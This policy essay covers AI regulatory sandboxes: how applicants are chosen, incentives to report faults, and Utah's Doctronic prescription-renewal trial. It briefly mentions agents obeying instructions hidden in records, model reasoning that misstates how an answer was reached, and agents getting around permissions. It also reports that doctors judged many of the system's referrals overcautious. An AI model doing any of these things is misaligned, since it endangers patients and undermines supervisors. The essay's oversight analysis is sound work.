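The usual criteria concern the applicant and its product, but with advanced AI, much of the risk comes from an underlying model that the applicant may not have built. An authority should therefore ask for five more things.

The authority needs safety evidence on the exact model version in the trial, including tests with the tools the system will use. A score on a medical exam is weak evidence of whether an agent would renew a prescription for the wrong patient or follow an instruction hidden in a record. The applicant should state who ran each test and which tests the system failed. If the model's developer won't share its results, the authority can have independent specialists test the model or reject the application.

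The authority next examines the developer's incident record. A clean record may only mean that nobody was looking for incidents, so it is more useful to ask how the developer discovered each incident, how long that took and what the developer changed afterwards. If an authority rejected every developer that reported an incident, later applicants would learn not to report theirs.

An applicant must also show that it controls updates. The prescription company should produce a contract that guarantees access to the agreed version until the trial ends, or at least enough notice to pause the trial before an update.

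Applicants' ability to pay compensation also matters. Despite the EU's relief from fines, Article 57(12) of the Act, in the copy published by Prighter, leaves participants liable for damage to third parties. Liability helps an injured patient only if the company has money or insurance. If errors are independent, a bad outcome for the prescription trial would be five injured patients, whose claims would total €1 million at an assumed average of €200,000 each. But if one fault affected every renewal and injured 400 patients, the claims would total €80 million, which would bankrupt most start-ups.

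A daily cap that limited the same fault to 150 wrong renewals would reduce the injuries to about 15 patients and the claims to about €3 million, which a small company might be able to insure. The authority can therefore admit firms with little capital if it sets tighter trial limits for them. Checking an insurance policy is far easier than judging economic viability, so the EDPS's objection doesn't apply here.

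Three organisations may share control of the prescription system, so the last question is which of them should apply. The developer trains the model, the prescription company builds the product, and the clinics use it, which makes them "deployers" under the AI Act. Under the December 2025 draft, the provider of the system applies, either alone or with deployers or other third parties. A clinic could not apply alone unless it had built the system itself.

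The prescription company should lead the application because it designed the product and chose the model. But the developer and the clinics should each sign commitments covering what only they control. The developer would promise to keep the model version available and report faults, and the clinics would promise to train their staff and stop using the system when told to. If the developer refuses to sign, the authority has to assume that the developer may change or withdraw the model at any time, and should admit the company only if the trial would remain safe in that case.

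### Favouritism

An authority can admit a company because of its political connections, its local jobs or a minister's enthusiasm. Goodwin fears such favouritism under the American SANDBOX Act, but it is also a risk in advisory sandboxes. Their participants get months of access to regulators, and investors may take admission as a sign of quality.

Publishing scores makes favouritism harder to hide. The authority would publish each admitted company's points on every criterion, a sentence of reasons and any interests that the assessors declared. It could publish rejected applicants' scores without names, so that they don't suffer for applying. The EU preamble requires transparent criteria and reasons for the applicant, but does not mention publishing scores. A rejected company can see its own file, but without published scores it can't tell whether the authority judged a rival by the same standard.

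A lottery goes further by taking the final choice away from officials. If 20 applicants meet the standard, a draw for 12 places gives each a 60 percent chance. But the draw ignores how much the authority could learn from each applicant, which may vary widely. The authority could admit the five with the highest scores and draw the other seven from the remaining 15, whose scores are probably too close to separate reliably. Even then, an official could help a friend by declaring the friend's rivals unqualified. The authority therefore has to publish the standard before applications arrive, and rejected applicants need their right of appeal.

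### Choosing only likely successes

Officials who need good news about their programme will prefer companies that look certain to succeed. This can happen without dishonesty, because a maturity criterion favours experienced teams with careful documents. The danger is that lawmakers will later treat the participants as typical.

Suppose half the companies that want to automate prescriptions have systems that make a serious error in 0.2 percent of renewals, and the other half's systems do so in 2 percent. If the authority admits only the safer half, the trial will suggest a rate of about 200 serious errors per 100,000 renewals. If parliament then abolishes the signature rule for everyone and the two halves handle equal numbers of renewals, the true rate will be 1,100 per 100,000.

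The remedy is to admit some weaker or less certain applicants, with tighter limits and closer review. Their trials must still be safe enough for the people exposed, so the authority might let them work only on old records, or with a doctor checking each renewal before it goes out. A policy note by CybeRights (2026), a University of Florence project, treats failure cases as central to what sandboxes should produce. An authority that wants such cases has to admit some applicants that might fail. If it admits only strong applicants, any later change in the law should require everyone else to meet the same standard.

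### Firms that need no relief

Some companies will apply mainly for the publicity or the contact with officials. They are attractive because they cause little trouble, but they take places and supervisors' time from firms that face a real obstacle.

The authority can filter out most applicants that don't need a sandbox by asking each one, in the call for applications, to name the rule or legal question and state what it could do on the first day of the trial that it can't do now. The authority should check the answer with the regulator responsible for the rule. If the law already allows the product, a letter confirming this will help the company more than nine months of supervision, and the authority can publish the answer for others in the same position.

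### Shutting out competitors

Even a fair selection process can distort a market if it requires novelty. If the first company with an AI prescription system gets a waiver, and a rival with a similar product is turned down six months later because the idea is no longer new, the first company has a temporary monopoly. Admitting the rival would also help the regulator interpret failures. If both systems fail in the same way, the problem probably lies in the task or the rule rather than in one company's software.

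Open cohorts help the authority select participants. The authority announces a question, such as whether pharmacists can catch errors once doctors stop signing prescriptions, and admits several companies that can help answer it. It repeats the call at fixed intervals, so a company that misses one round knows when the next begins. Any waiver should apply to every participant in the cohort on the same terms, except for limits that reflect differences in risk.

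The authority will still lack the capacity to admit every competitor. It can shorten the trials or limit how many customers each participant may serve, so that participants don't capture the market before others may enter. It should also publish any guidance it gives a participant that would apply equally to others, leaving out trade secrets. For example, the prescription company's competitors would learn how closely a doctor has to check a renewal, but not how the company's software works.

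## Giving participants reasons to join and to report honestly

Even if a regulator selects participants fairly, the companies it most needs to study may never apply. Contributors to CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026) fear that organisations will stay away because the time, resources and exposure involved in a trial outweigh the benefits. They add that there is little solid economic analysis of those benefits.

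Once a company has joined, the regulator also depends on it to report problems. The prescription company will usually learn of a fault before the regulator does, and the more it values its place in the trial, the more reason it has not to report it.

### What a company gains

Nearly every sandbox offers guidance. In the fintech sandbox of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), each firm gets a case officer who helps it design the test and complete the paperwork for authorisation. The FCA may also give a firm temporary permission for certain activities, so that it can start testing before it has a full licence. For a company that a rule clearly blocks, a waiver is worth more than guidance or temporary permission. Faster approval is harder to value, because the AI Act requires only that assessors use the exit report to speed up their work "to a reasonable extent".

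Some schemes offer resources. According to CoinGeek, Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox++ gives financial institutions technical support and free use of graphics processors at the AI Supercomputing Centre of Cyberport, the city's technology hub. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation* describes how the FCA's separate Digital Sandbox provides datasets that comply with data protection law. In the EU, Article 59 of the AI Act lets participants reuse personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest, and the preamble encourages authorities to provide testing facilities or refer companies to them.

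Free computing power attracts a start-up more than a large bank, which can buy its own. It may also help the regulator, because the operator can keep an independent record of tests that run on machines the participant doesn't control.

Admission can also improve a company's reputation and, through that, its finances. ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* reports that nearly 60 percent of Digital Sandbox participants secured funding, partnerships or industry recognition. Without a comparison group, that figure is weak evidence that the sandbox helped, because promising companies find partners anyway.

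### What it costs

Staff time is probably the largest burden on a small company. If two employees of a ten-person start-up spend half their time on a trial for nine months, the company loses a tenth of its working capacity during the trial. Each additional regulator adds to the work. Hilary Allen, a law professor who is sceptical of sandboxes, describes an example in *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On* (2025). In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, but each firm had to meet every country's criteria. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round.

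The company also has to show the regulator its weaknesses. EU authorities must keep what they learn confidential, and they may publish an exit report only if the company agrees. These rules protect trade secrets, but they also let a company keep an embarrassing report from its customers. The CybeRights note suggests a confidential technical file for regulators and a public summary of how the participant dealt with the risks.

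Under the EU preamble that Europalov reproduces, small and medium-sized companies and public bodies pay nothing unless their trial causes exceptional costs, and the authority should warn them of such costs in advance. The authority may charge other participants its actual costs, and it should announce the fee before they start. If the authority claims exceptional costs, its invoice should explain each cost and how the authority calculated it.

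The preamble does not define exceptional costs, which could matter for AI agents. Suppose the authority pays outside specialists €40,000 to attack the prescription system. The start-up pays nothing if the authority treats this as a normal part of testing an agent, but the authority may bill the start-up if it considers the cost exceptional. An authority that wants small companies to apply should define exceptional costs in the call for applications.

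### Protection from fines under Article 57(12)

The EU's main legal incentive is protection from fines under Article 57(12) of the AI Act. To qualify, a participant must keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers only administrative fines, and Article 57(12) contains nothing about criminal penalties.

The Act does not define good faith here. Suppose the regulator tells the prescription company that doctors must be able to see why the system proposed a renewal. If the company adds an explanation to the screen and the regulator later decides that it was too brief, the company should pay no fine, because it made an honest attempt. It could hardly claim that protection if it had hidden the explanation behind three menus because reading it slowed the doctors down.

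A participating company is protected from fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. If the data protection authority did so but the medicines regulator did not, the medicines regulator can still fine the company. The company therefore has a reason to invite more regulators, despite the extra meetings.

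The wording leaves some doubt about who is protected. The rule on damages refers to both "providers and prospective providers", but the conditions for avoiding a fine mention only "prospective providers". A company that already sells an older version of its system might wonder whether it is protected from fines. It probably is, since the Act allows both groups to join and contains no reason to treat them differently, but a cautious company would ask the authority to confirm this in writing. Neither rule mentions deployers, so the 20 clinics should ask too.

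The protection also does not seem to cover what the company did before the trial. If it trained its model on unlawfully obtained patient records before then, it was not acting under a sandbox plan. The CybeRights contributors discuss the same example and argue that a sandbox should not shield such a violation.

The state can waive its own fines, but claims for damages belong to the injured patients, who never agreed to the sandbox plan. The company may be able to use the regulator's guidance as evidence that it took reasonable care, but that evidence won't help where the law imposes liability without fault.

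One contributor to the CybeRights note wants people harmed in a trial to have a clear way to hold the state liable as well as the company. This would help them if the company went bankrupt, and it would give the authority a financial reason to be careful about what it approves.

### Do investors reward participants?

The best evidence that firms benefit from joining a sandbox comes from the FCA's. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses investment deals recorded in the PitchBook database to track the fundraising of 56 firms from 2014 to mid-2019. These firms are what remained of the 118 that entered the sandbox in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019, after excluding those with missing data and eight that belonged to large or listed groups.

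The researchers compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later cohort. The FCA selects firms it considers innovative, so simply comparing entrants with other fintech firms would be misleading. Both cohorts passed the same selection, so a difference between them is more likely to come from entering the sandbox. They were broadly similar in age and other measured characteristics, and the earlier entrants had not been raising more money before they entered.

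After entry, firms raised about 15 percent more capital than those still waiting to enter, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half relative to the average of 6.1 percent. The effect on the amount raised faded after about two years. The increase was also about 15 percent when sandbox firms were compared with 158 similar firms that never entered.

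The 15 percent estimate is less certain than it looks. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, this makes the estimate depend partly on the unit of money. They also found positive effects with other statistical models, but the change in the chance of raising capital is easier to interpret.

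They tested three explanations: publicity, a stamp of approval that reassures investors, and lower regulatory costs. They argued that publicity alone should benefit all kinds of firms, but young and small firms gained most, and more of the money came from first-time and American investors, who probably knew less about the firms. This suggests that admission reassured investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less advice from the case officer. But the researchers concede in a footnote that publicity could also help young firms most, so the tests don't fully separate the effect of publicity from that of approval.

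The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), reports the same effects on funding. It also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to stay in business than comparable firms and obtained substantially more patents.

A second study of the same five cohorts reached a different result. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) matched sandbox start-ups with others founded in the same industry and year. In the 38 pairs used to study fundraising, the sandbox firms raised capital in about 17 percent of quarters and their matches in 13 percent, but the sandbox firms' own rate fell from about 20 percent before entry to 16 percent afterwards. Company accounts also showed no significant growth in assets or staff after entry. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox does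 more to pick out better firms than to improve them.

Their sample is too small to settle the disagreement. They estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising capital by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That range includes a gain of 3.1 points, but not a 50% increase from their firms' higher starting rate. They suggest that the results differ partly because the two studies controlled for company characteristics differently.

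Hellmann and colleagues also found a benefit for firms outside the sandbox. After a start-up entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry within two or three quarters, and more of the industry's firms raised capital a year later. Knight and Mitchell warn in *The Sandbox Paradox* that sandboxes may be unfair to competitors left outside. Hellmann and colleagues' result suggests that some of those competitors benefit too, although an industry that was about to grow anyway could show the same pattern.

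None of this evidence shows whether customers were better off. This is Allen's main objection to the evidence, which she says focuses on funding and patents. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that sandboxes raise overall welfare.

### From fintech firms to AI developers

Like the firms in these studies, the prescription company is small, needs investors, and sells in a regulated market where few outsiders can judge its product. A regulator's decision to admit it to a sandbox could reassure investors much as the FCA's decisions did.

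The findings are a poor guide to large developers of general-purpose models. An extra $700,000 would make no difference to them, and investors already know who they are. When Cornelli and colleagues restored firms from large groups to their sample, those firms did not raise more money after entry. A large developer is more likely to join for protection from fines or for early influence on how regulators read the law. It may also decide that it is safest to show regulators as little as possible.

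Even for small AI companies, the effect may be weaker today. Admission to the FCA's sandbox meant that a respected regulator had chosen the firm. The EU wants its AI sandboxes to be widely available, and investors will probably read less into admission if most eligible applicants get in. Case officers also have less to help with, because many AI products need no licence, whereas a fintech firm often needs the FCA's authorisation before it can trade.

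Both studies suggest that much of the advantage comes from being chosen. Cornelli and colleagues found the strongest effect in the first two quarters after entry, when the tests could have revealed little about the product. The company gets much of its reward before it has reported anything, so the regulator can't withhold it until the company proves honest. The regulator can only threaten to expel the company, which gives the company another reason to hide a fault.

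### When does it pay to report a fault?

Suppose the prescription company discovers that its system sometimes misreads a dose. If it tells the regulator, it must pause the trial, which costs €100,000. It also sees a 30 percent chance of losing its place, which it values at €1 million:

€100,000 + 0.3 × €1,000,000 = €400,000

If the company says nothing, it expects a 20 percent chance that the regulator finds out and expels it:

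0.2 × €1,000,000 = €200,000

With these invented figures, hiding the fault costs less than reporting it. The regulator can change this by lowering the cost of reporting or raising the cost of concealment.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special rules | €400,000 | €200,000 | Hide |
| Protected reporting: no expulsion for a fault reported promptly | €100,000 | €200,000 | Report |
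| Penalty of €1.5 million for concealment | €400,000 | €500,000 | Report |
| Independent log that raises the chance of discovery to 60 percent | €400,000 | €600,000 | Report |

Protected reporting places little burden on the regulator and is compatible with the AI Act. An authority may suspend a test if no effective mitigation is possible, so a fault that the company can fix need not end the trial. The authority should say so in the sandbox plan, because a company that only hopes for leniency will still weigh the risk of expulsion when deciding whether to report a fault. A company that reports a fault should keep its place in the sandbox, but the authority should still be able to pause the trial while patients are in danger. The protection should exclude faults that the company knew about when it applied, or applicants could conceal them until they were admitted.

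**Penalties for concealment** have to be large when discovery is unlikely. In this example, hiding a fault is cheaper than reporting it if the penalty is below €1 million. But a start-up with only €300,000 can't pay more than that, whatever the penalty, so its expected cost of hiding is at most €260,000 and it still has a reason to hide the fault. Penalties can also discourage a company from looking for faults, since it can't be penalised for concealing those it never found. The sandbox plan should therefore require the company to run specific tests and hand over all the results.

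**Independent logs** don't depend on the company's wealth. If the fault affects one renewal in 100, a regulator that checks about 90 randomly chosen renewals has a 60 percent chance of seeing it at least once, provided the checker recognises a wrong dose. A rarer fault needs a much larger sample. The log should also record changes to the system. The CybeRights note warns that without a reliable record of who changed what, blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, who may not have been best placed to prevent the harm.

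**Liability** adds to the cost of hiding a fault. Suppose the fault would injure five patients if the company kept quiet, claims average €200,000, and each patient has a one in four chance of proving their case. Expected claims are then €250,000, which raises the cost of hiding the fault to €450,000, just above the cost of reporting it.

**Insurance** can undo this effect. If the insurer pays every claim, the company's cost of hiding a fault falls back to €200,000. The policy could exclude faults that the company knowingly concealed, but patients injured by such a fault might then get nothing if the company is bankrupt. It would be better for the insurer to pay the patients and then recover the money from the company.

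For a small company, protected reporting combined with a log is probably the best choice. Reporting then costs the company €100,000 and hiding costs €600,000, so it would still report even if some estimates were badly wrong. But the calculation treats the company as a single decision-maker, and an engineer may want to report a fault while a manager wants to wait until the next funding round closes. Staff should therefore be able to contact the regulator directly, and the terms of participation should forbid the company from punishing them for it.

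### Does protection encourage carelessness?

A company that can't be fined may spend less on preventing mistakes. The usual reply is that it must still compensate anyone it injures, and that a small trial limits the harm. Both points have some merit, but limiting the harm also limits the compensation the company might owe, which can weaken its incentive to prevent mistakes.

A small trial limits the damage, but it also reduces the liability that is supposed to make the company careful. Suppose an extra check of the drug database costs €50,000 and halves the number of serious errors. On the earlier estimate that the trial would injure two patients, the check prevents one of those injuries. This saves the company €200,000 if every injured patient sues and wins, but only €40,000 if one in five does, so in the second case the company would save money by skipping the check. If the trial were ten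 times as large and one in five still sued and won, the same check would save the company €400,000, well above its cost.

The conditions in Article 57(12) can make up for some of this. If the sandbox plan requires the database check, a company that skips it has broken the plan and loses its protection from fines. The authority can treat concealment the same way by including a duty to report known faults in the terms of participation. A company that hid a fault would then risk a fine for any related breach of the AI Act, even without a new law on concealment.

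This works only if the authority thought of the precaution beforehand. A company that follows the plan, the terms and the guidance but is careless about something they don't mention could still escape a fine, so the terms should also include a general duty to take reasonable care. Even then, a hidden fault may harm patients without breaching the AI Act. The authority could not impose a fine under the Act in that case, and would need another sanction in the terms, such as expulsion.

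## Supervising a trial while it runs

To supervise a trial, an authority compares what happens with what the participant agreed to do, so it needs a sandbox plan precise enough for that comparison. For the prescription trial, the plan might contain these entries:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Objective | Find out whether pharmacists catch serious errors once no doctor signs |
| Timetable | Two weeks of tests on old records, then 80 days at up to 50 renewals a day |
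| Methods | Doctors check the first 250 renewals before issue and a random tenth of the rest afterwards |
| Risk controls | A fixed model version, a list of permitted drugs, and the patient's full record for the pharmacist |
| Contacts | A doctor and an engineer at the company, and one official each at the ministry, the region and the data protection authority, all with deputies |
| Stopping rules | Pause after any death or hospital admission that the system may have caused, or after five serious errors in the first 250 renewals |

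If the system makes serious errors in 0.5 percent of renewals, as the regulator assumed, the chance of five or more serious errors in the first 250 is only about 1 percent. If the true rate is 5 percent, the chance is over 99 percent. The rule would therefore rarely interrupt a sound trial and would almost always catch a system ten times worse than expected. The company and the regulator should agree on the number in advance, because once the errors have happened the company may find a reason to discount each one.

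### The rules that Utah relaxed

Utah has published much of the paperwork from its trial with Doctronic. The agreement has "draft" in its heading, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor.

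To allow this, the Division agreed not to enforce three sets of rules:

- the ban on unlicensed practice, so far as it covers the system's renewals
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
- rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct, for clinicians who only lend their names to the renewals and have no direct contact with patients or other providers

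The relief from the requirement to keep medical records is hard to justify, because a patient's next doctor may need to know what the system asked and why it renewed the prescription. Doctronic promised to log every decision point for review, but that doesn't give the patient a record to take elsewhere.

Utah could exempt Doctronic only from state rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. If the FDA did intervene, it might end the trial even if the system was performing well.

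### Reviews and monthly reports

Doctors check Doctronic's first renewals before they are issued, review those for the next 1,000 patients after issue, and then check only a monthly sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports instead that the company checks only 10 percent of cases in the second phase. If this is a change of plan rather than a reporting error, it removes most of the second phase's protection.

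Every month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests the system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also report complaints and include a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with names removed. The agreement lists the measures for each phase but sets no pass mark for any of them, so the Office has to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

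Utah's newer agreements are stricter about this. Nolla Health's acne system must agree with doctors at least 95 percent of the time before it can move to lighter review, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must also have caught every "hard stop", a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug and should go straight to a doctor. The second condition is more useful, since a high average can hide a few dangerous mistakes.

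About three months after the trial launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases in which its system and the doctors disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The state and the company had agreed to collect core safety data first and leave most measures of benefit until later, so the evidence of benefits was still anecdotal.

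The results for the first five months appeared in May 2026. The system proposed a renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9 percent. After a second doctor reviewed that 9 percent, at least one doctor had approved 97 percent of the proposed renewals, counting every split decision in the system's favour. Doctors considered 31 percent of the referrals overcautious, or about 9 percent of all requests.

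Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and the sample was small. In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) found no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, lists third-party validation of the reported data among the improvements. Seven months into the partnership, the trial was still in its first phase.

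### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after the system had gone live, and on 20 April it called for immediate suspension. The board argued that a clinician needs to reassess the dose, side effects and drug interactions at every refill, and that patients who go without this review may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the state could modify or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also complained that the letter, which 11 of the board's 14 members had signed, had not come from a public meeting.

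The American College of Physicians objected to any AI system that approves prescription renewals without a doctor's review at the time. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports concerns that patients with substance use disorders might manipulate the trial's system and that the system might miss clinical cues a doctor would catch. The first concern is weaker here because the trial excludes controlled substances.

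The board's clinical argument relies on a higher standard than ordinary practice meets. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without the prescriber. But the Office admits that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and a missing medical history matters most in long-term illness, which the trial covers.

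The state's reason for refusing was sound while doctors checked everything, but it doesn't address the objection to the later phases. The state could have allowed the second phase to start only after the board had assessed the data. Doctronic had already proposed sharing its performance results with the board, so this would have added little work.

The criticism did lead to changes. On 6 May, the Office proposed several corrections:

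- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from its list, along with similar drugs.
- Before renewing a blood thinner, the system should ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting drugs. Any worrying answer should send the patient to a doctor.
- Patients on blood thinners should get 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor at around day 90.
- The system should encourage patients to share their health records or speak to a clinician, and record the reasons if they decline both. The Office rejected a strict requirement because many adults in Utah have no regular doctor whose records the system could use.

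The Office also found a problem in Doctronic's public terms of service. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Becker's Hospital Review reports a price of $4 per renewal, so the $200 cap would have applied to most patients. The agreement expressly preserved patients' legal remedies, but the customer terms could have discouraged patients from using them. More than six months after signing the agreement, the Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and no longer applying the cap. A supervisor should review the customer terms before any patient sees them.

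The state's slides list clearer liability terms and clearer procedures for certain drugs. The state and the board have also formed a joint working group. Nolla met the board before its trial began, and as a result a doctor chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### Incidents and deadlines

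Suppose a pharmacist in the prescription trial notices a renewal for twice the patient's usual dose. The company should immediately pause renewals of that drug and phone the named officials. The regulator can then use the logs to find every renewal of the drug by the same model version, and the clinics can call those patients before anyone knows the cause. If the fault may affect other drugs, the whole trial should pause. The engineers' correction should go through the same tests and doctors' checks as any other material update.

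Legal deadlines allow much more time than this. The table shows how many more renewals the system could issue if it continued at 50 a day until the deadline.

| Scheme | Deadline for reporting | Renewals by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US SANDBOX Act | 72 hours | 150 |
| EU AI Act, death | 10 days | 500 |
| EU AI Act, other serious harm to health | 15 days | 750 |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | No separate deadline; monthly reports | Up to about 1,500 |

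The EU periods are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it learns of and may well do so immediately, but the agreement doesn't require it to report within a fixed number of hours.

For an automated system, even 72 hours is too long to wait for the first warning of a problem. The sandbox plan could require a telephone call on the same day and allow 72 hours for a written account. The company should call even if it does not yet know the cause, because finding the cause often requires the regulator's help.

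### Suspending or ending a trial

Either Utah or Doctronic can end the trial at any time and for any reason. The company loses its protection from enforcement when it receives notice of termination. For lesser failures, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix them. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement lapses and the Division can use its ordinary powers. These terms give the state more freedom than the American bill, which normally gives a company at least 30 days to correct a breach.

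Under Article 57 of the AI Act, EU authorities can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing, or the company's participation in the sandbox, if a significant risk can't be effectively reduced. They must then inform the AI Office. For tests in real-world conditions, Article 76 also lets the market surveillance authority, which checks products for compliance, suspend or end a test after a serious incident or if the participant isn't meeting the conditions. The authority can instead order changes to the test, which will often be better. For example, if prescription renewals are going wrong only for blood thinners, it can exclude those drugs and let the rest of the test continue.

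The data protection authorities involved in a trial keep their usual powers, so they could order the prescription company to stop using patients' records. That would in practice stop the trial, even if the health regulator was satisfied with the medicine. The data protection authorities and the health regulator should therefore agree in advance how to warn each other.

A sudden stop can also harm patients. Someone with two tablets left needs a prescription the next day, so the plan should name the doctors who will take over the open requests. Without that arrangement, officials may hesitate to stop a trial they believe is dangerous.

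### Notice, consent and human review

Before Doctronic's system discusses a renewal, it must tell the patient that it is an AI, who runs it, how the company will use their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge this before continuing. Doctronic may not sell patients' data or use it for advertising, even in anonymous form. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor.

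Patients must also consent to the trial and can ask for a doctor at any point. They are less free to choose a doctor if seeing one takes much longer or costs much more. Doctronic's ordinary video visit costs $39, almost ten times as much as an AI renewal. A patient who refuses the AI should not have to pay that difference, at least while the trial lasts.

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lists conditions for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Article 76 requires authorities to check them inside a sandbox as well. In the Act as adopted in 2024, these include:

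- **Consent.** People must agree freely before they take part, after learning about the aims and length of the test, any inconvenience, and their rights. The provider must document this and give them a copy.
- **Withdrawal.** They can leave at any time without a reason or a disadvantage, and ask for the deletion of their personal data.
- **Oversight.** Qualified people must supervise the test.
- **Reversal.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
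- **Time.** The test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more.
- **Vulnerable people.** Those who are vulnerable because of age or disability need appropriate protection.

A sandbox authority may waive the last two conditions. Waiving the time limit makes sense if harm takes more than a year to appear. A supervised trial seems much less likely to need an exemption from protecting vulnerable people. Doctronic's list, for example, includes two drugs for Alzheimer's disease. Some patients who take them can't give a reliable medical history or understand what they are consenting to, so a carer or doctor needs to take part.

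A pharmacist can cancel a renewal before handing over the tablets, but nobody can reverse it once the patient has taken them. The prescription trial therefore needs a check between the system's decision and the patient to meet the condition in any useful sense. If a trial has no such check, the authority should limit the system to making recommendations to a person.

### Who pays for an injury?

Patients can bring claims against Doctronic, which must also cover claims against the Office and the Division that arise from its work. The state therefore has little financial reason to supervise well. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

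Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, who says the courts haven't settled whether the company behind an AI is liable for mistakes in the same way as a doctor who signs off on a decision. Patients in a trial should not have to pay for the lawsuit that settles this question. The sandbox plan could require the company's insurer to pay for injuries the system caused, without proof of fault. The insurer could then dispute with the model's developer who bears the cost.

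### People who cannot refuse

A pedestrian who encounters a delivery robot being tested hasn't consented to the trial. The AI Act's conditions may not help, because they protect the "subjects" of a test, which the Act defines as people who participate in it. Software trials can also involve people who never joined them, such as a patient's relative whom an AI agent telephones or reads about in the patient's record.

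The Act's exception to consent suggests a way to deal with such cases. It allows law enforcement tests without consent where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test has no negative effect on the people concerned and the authority running it deletes their data afterwards. A city could not promise that a robot will never hit anyone, but it could require the robots to be no more dangerous to pedestrians than the vans and bicycles they replace. Pedestrians get nothing in return for extra risk, unlike patients, who may reasonably accept a small one to get their tablets faster.

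Bystanders also need a way to complain or to stop the machine. Each robot could display a phone number for someone who can halt it, and the operator could delete images of passers-by within a day. An AI agent that contacts outsiders should identify itself and offer contact with a person instead. These measures don't amount to consent, so the authority should also set a lower threshold for pausing the trial than it would if everyone exposed had volunteered.

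### Logs and access for advanced AI

A monthly table of approvals and refusals tells a supervisor little about why an AI agent did something. For each decision, the supervisor needs to be able to see:

- the version of the model, its instructions and the reference data it used
- everything the patient entered and every record the system retrieved
- each tool the agent used, with the time and the result
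- any warning, and what the system or a person did about it
- who reviewed the decision and how long they took

The supervisor should be able to read these logs directly, rerun stored cases on the same version and check the company's summaries. The model's written reasoning can help locate a fault, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. The tool records are usually better evidence. They would show, for example, that the drug database failed to respond and the system issued the renewal anyway.

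Doctronic's proposal includes a monitoring system in which a second language model reviews every conversation. The system can cover far more cases than doctors can. But the company built it, and the second model may miss the same errors as the first, so the state also needs to read a sample of the original conversations.

Officials can't read every log entry. If each of the 4,000 renewals in the prescription trial produced 30 entries and an official spent one minute on each, the work would take 2,000 hours, or more than a year for one person. Officials have to search for suspicious patterns instead, which requires knowing how agents fail. A health regulator's pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose but may not recognise an agent that has found a way around a permission, and an engineer might have the opposite problem.

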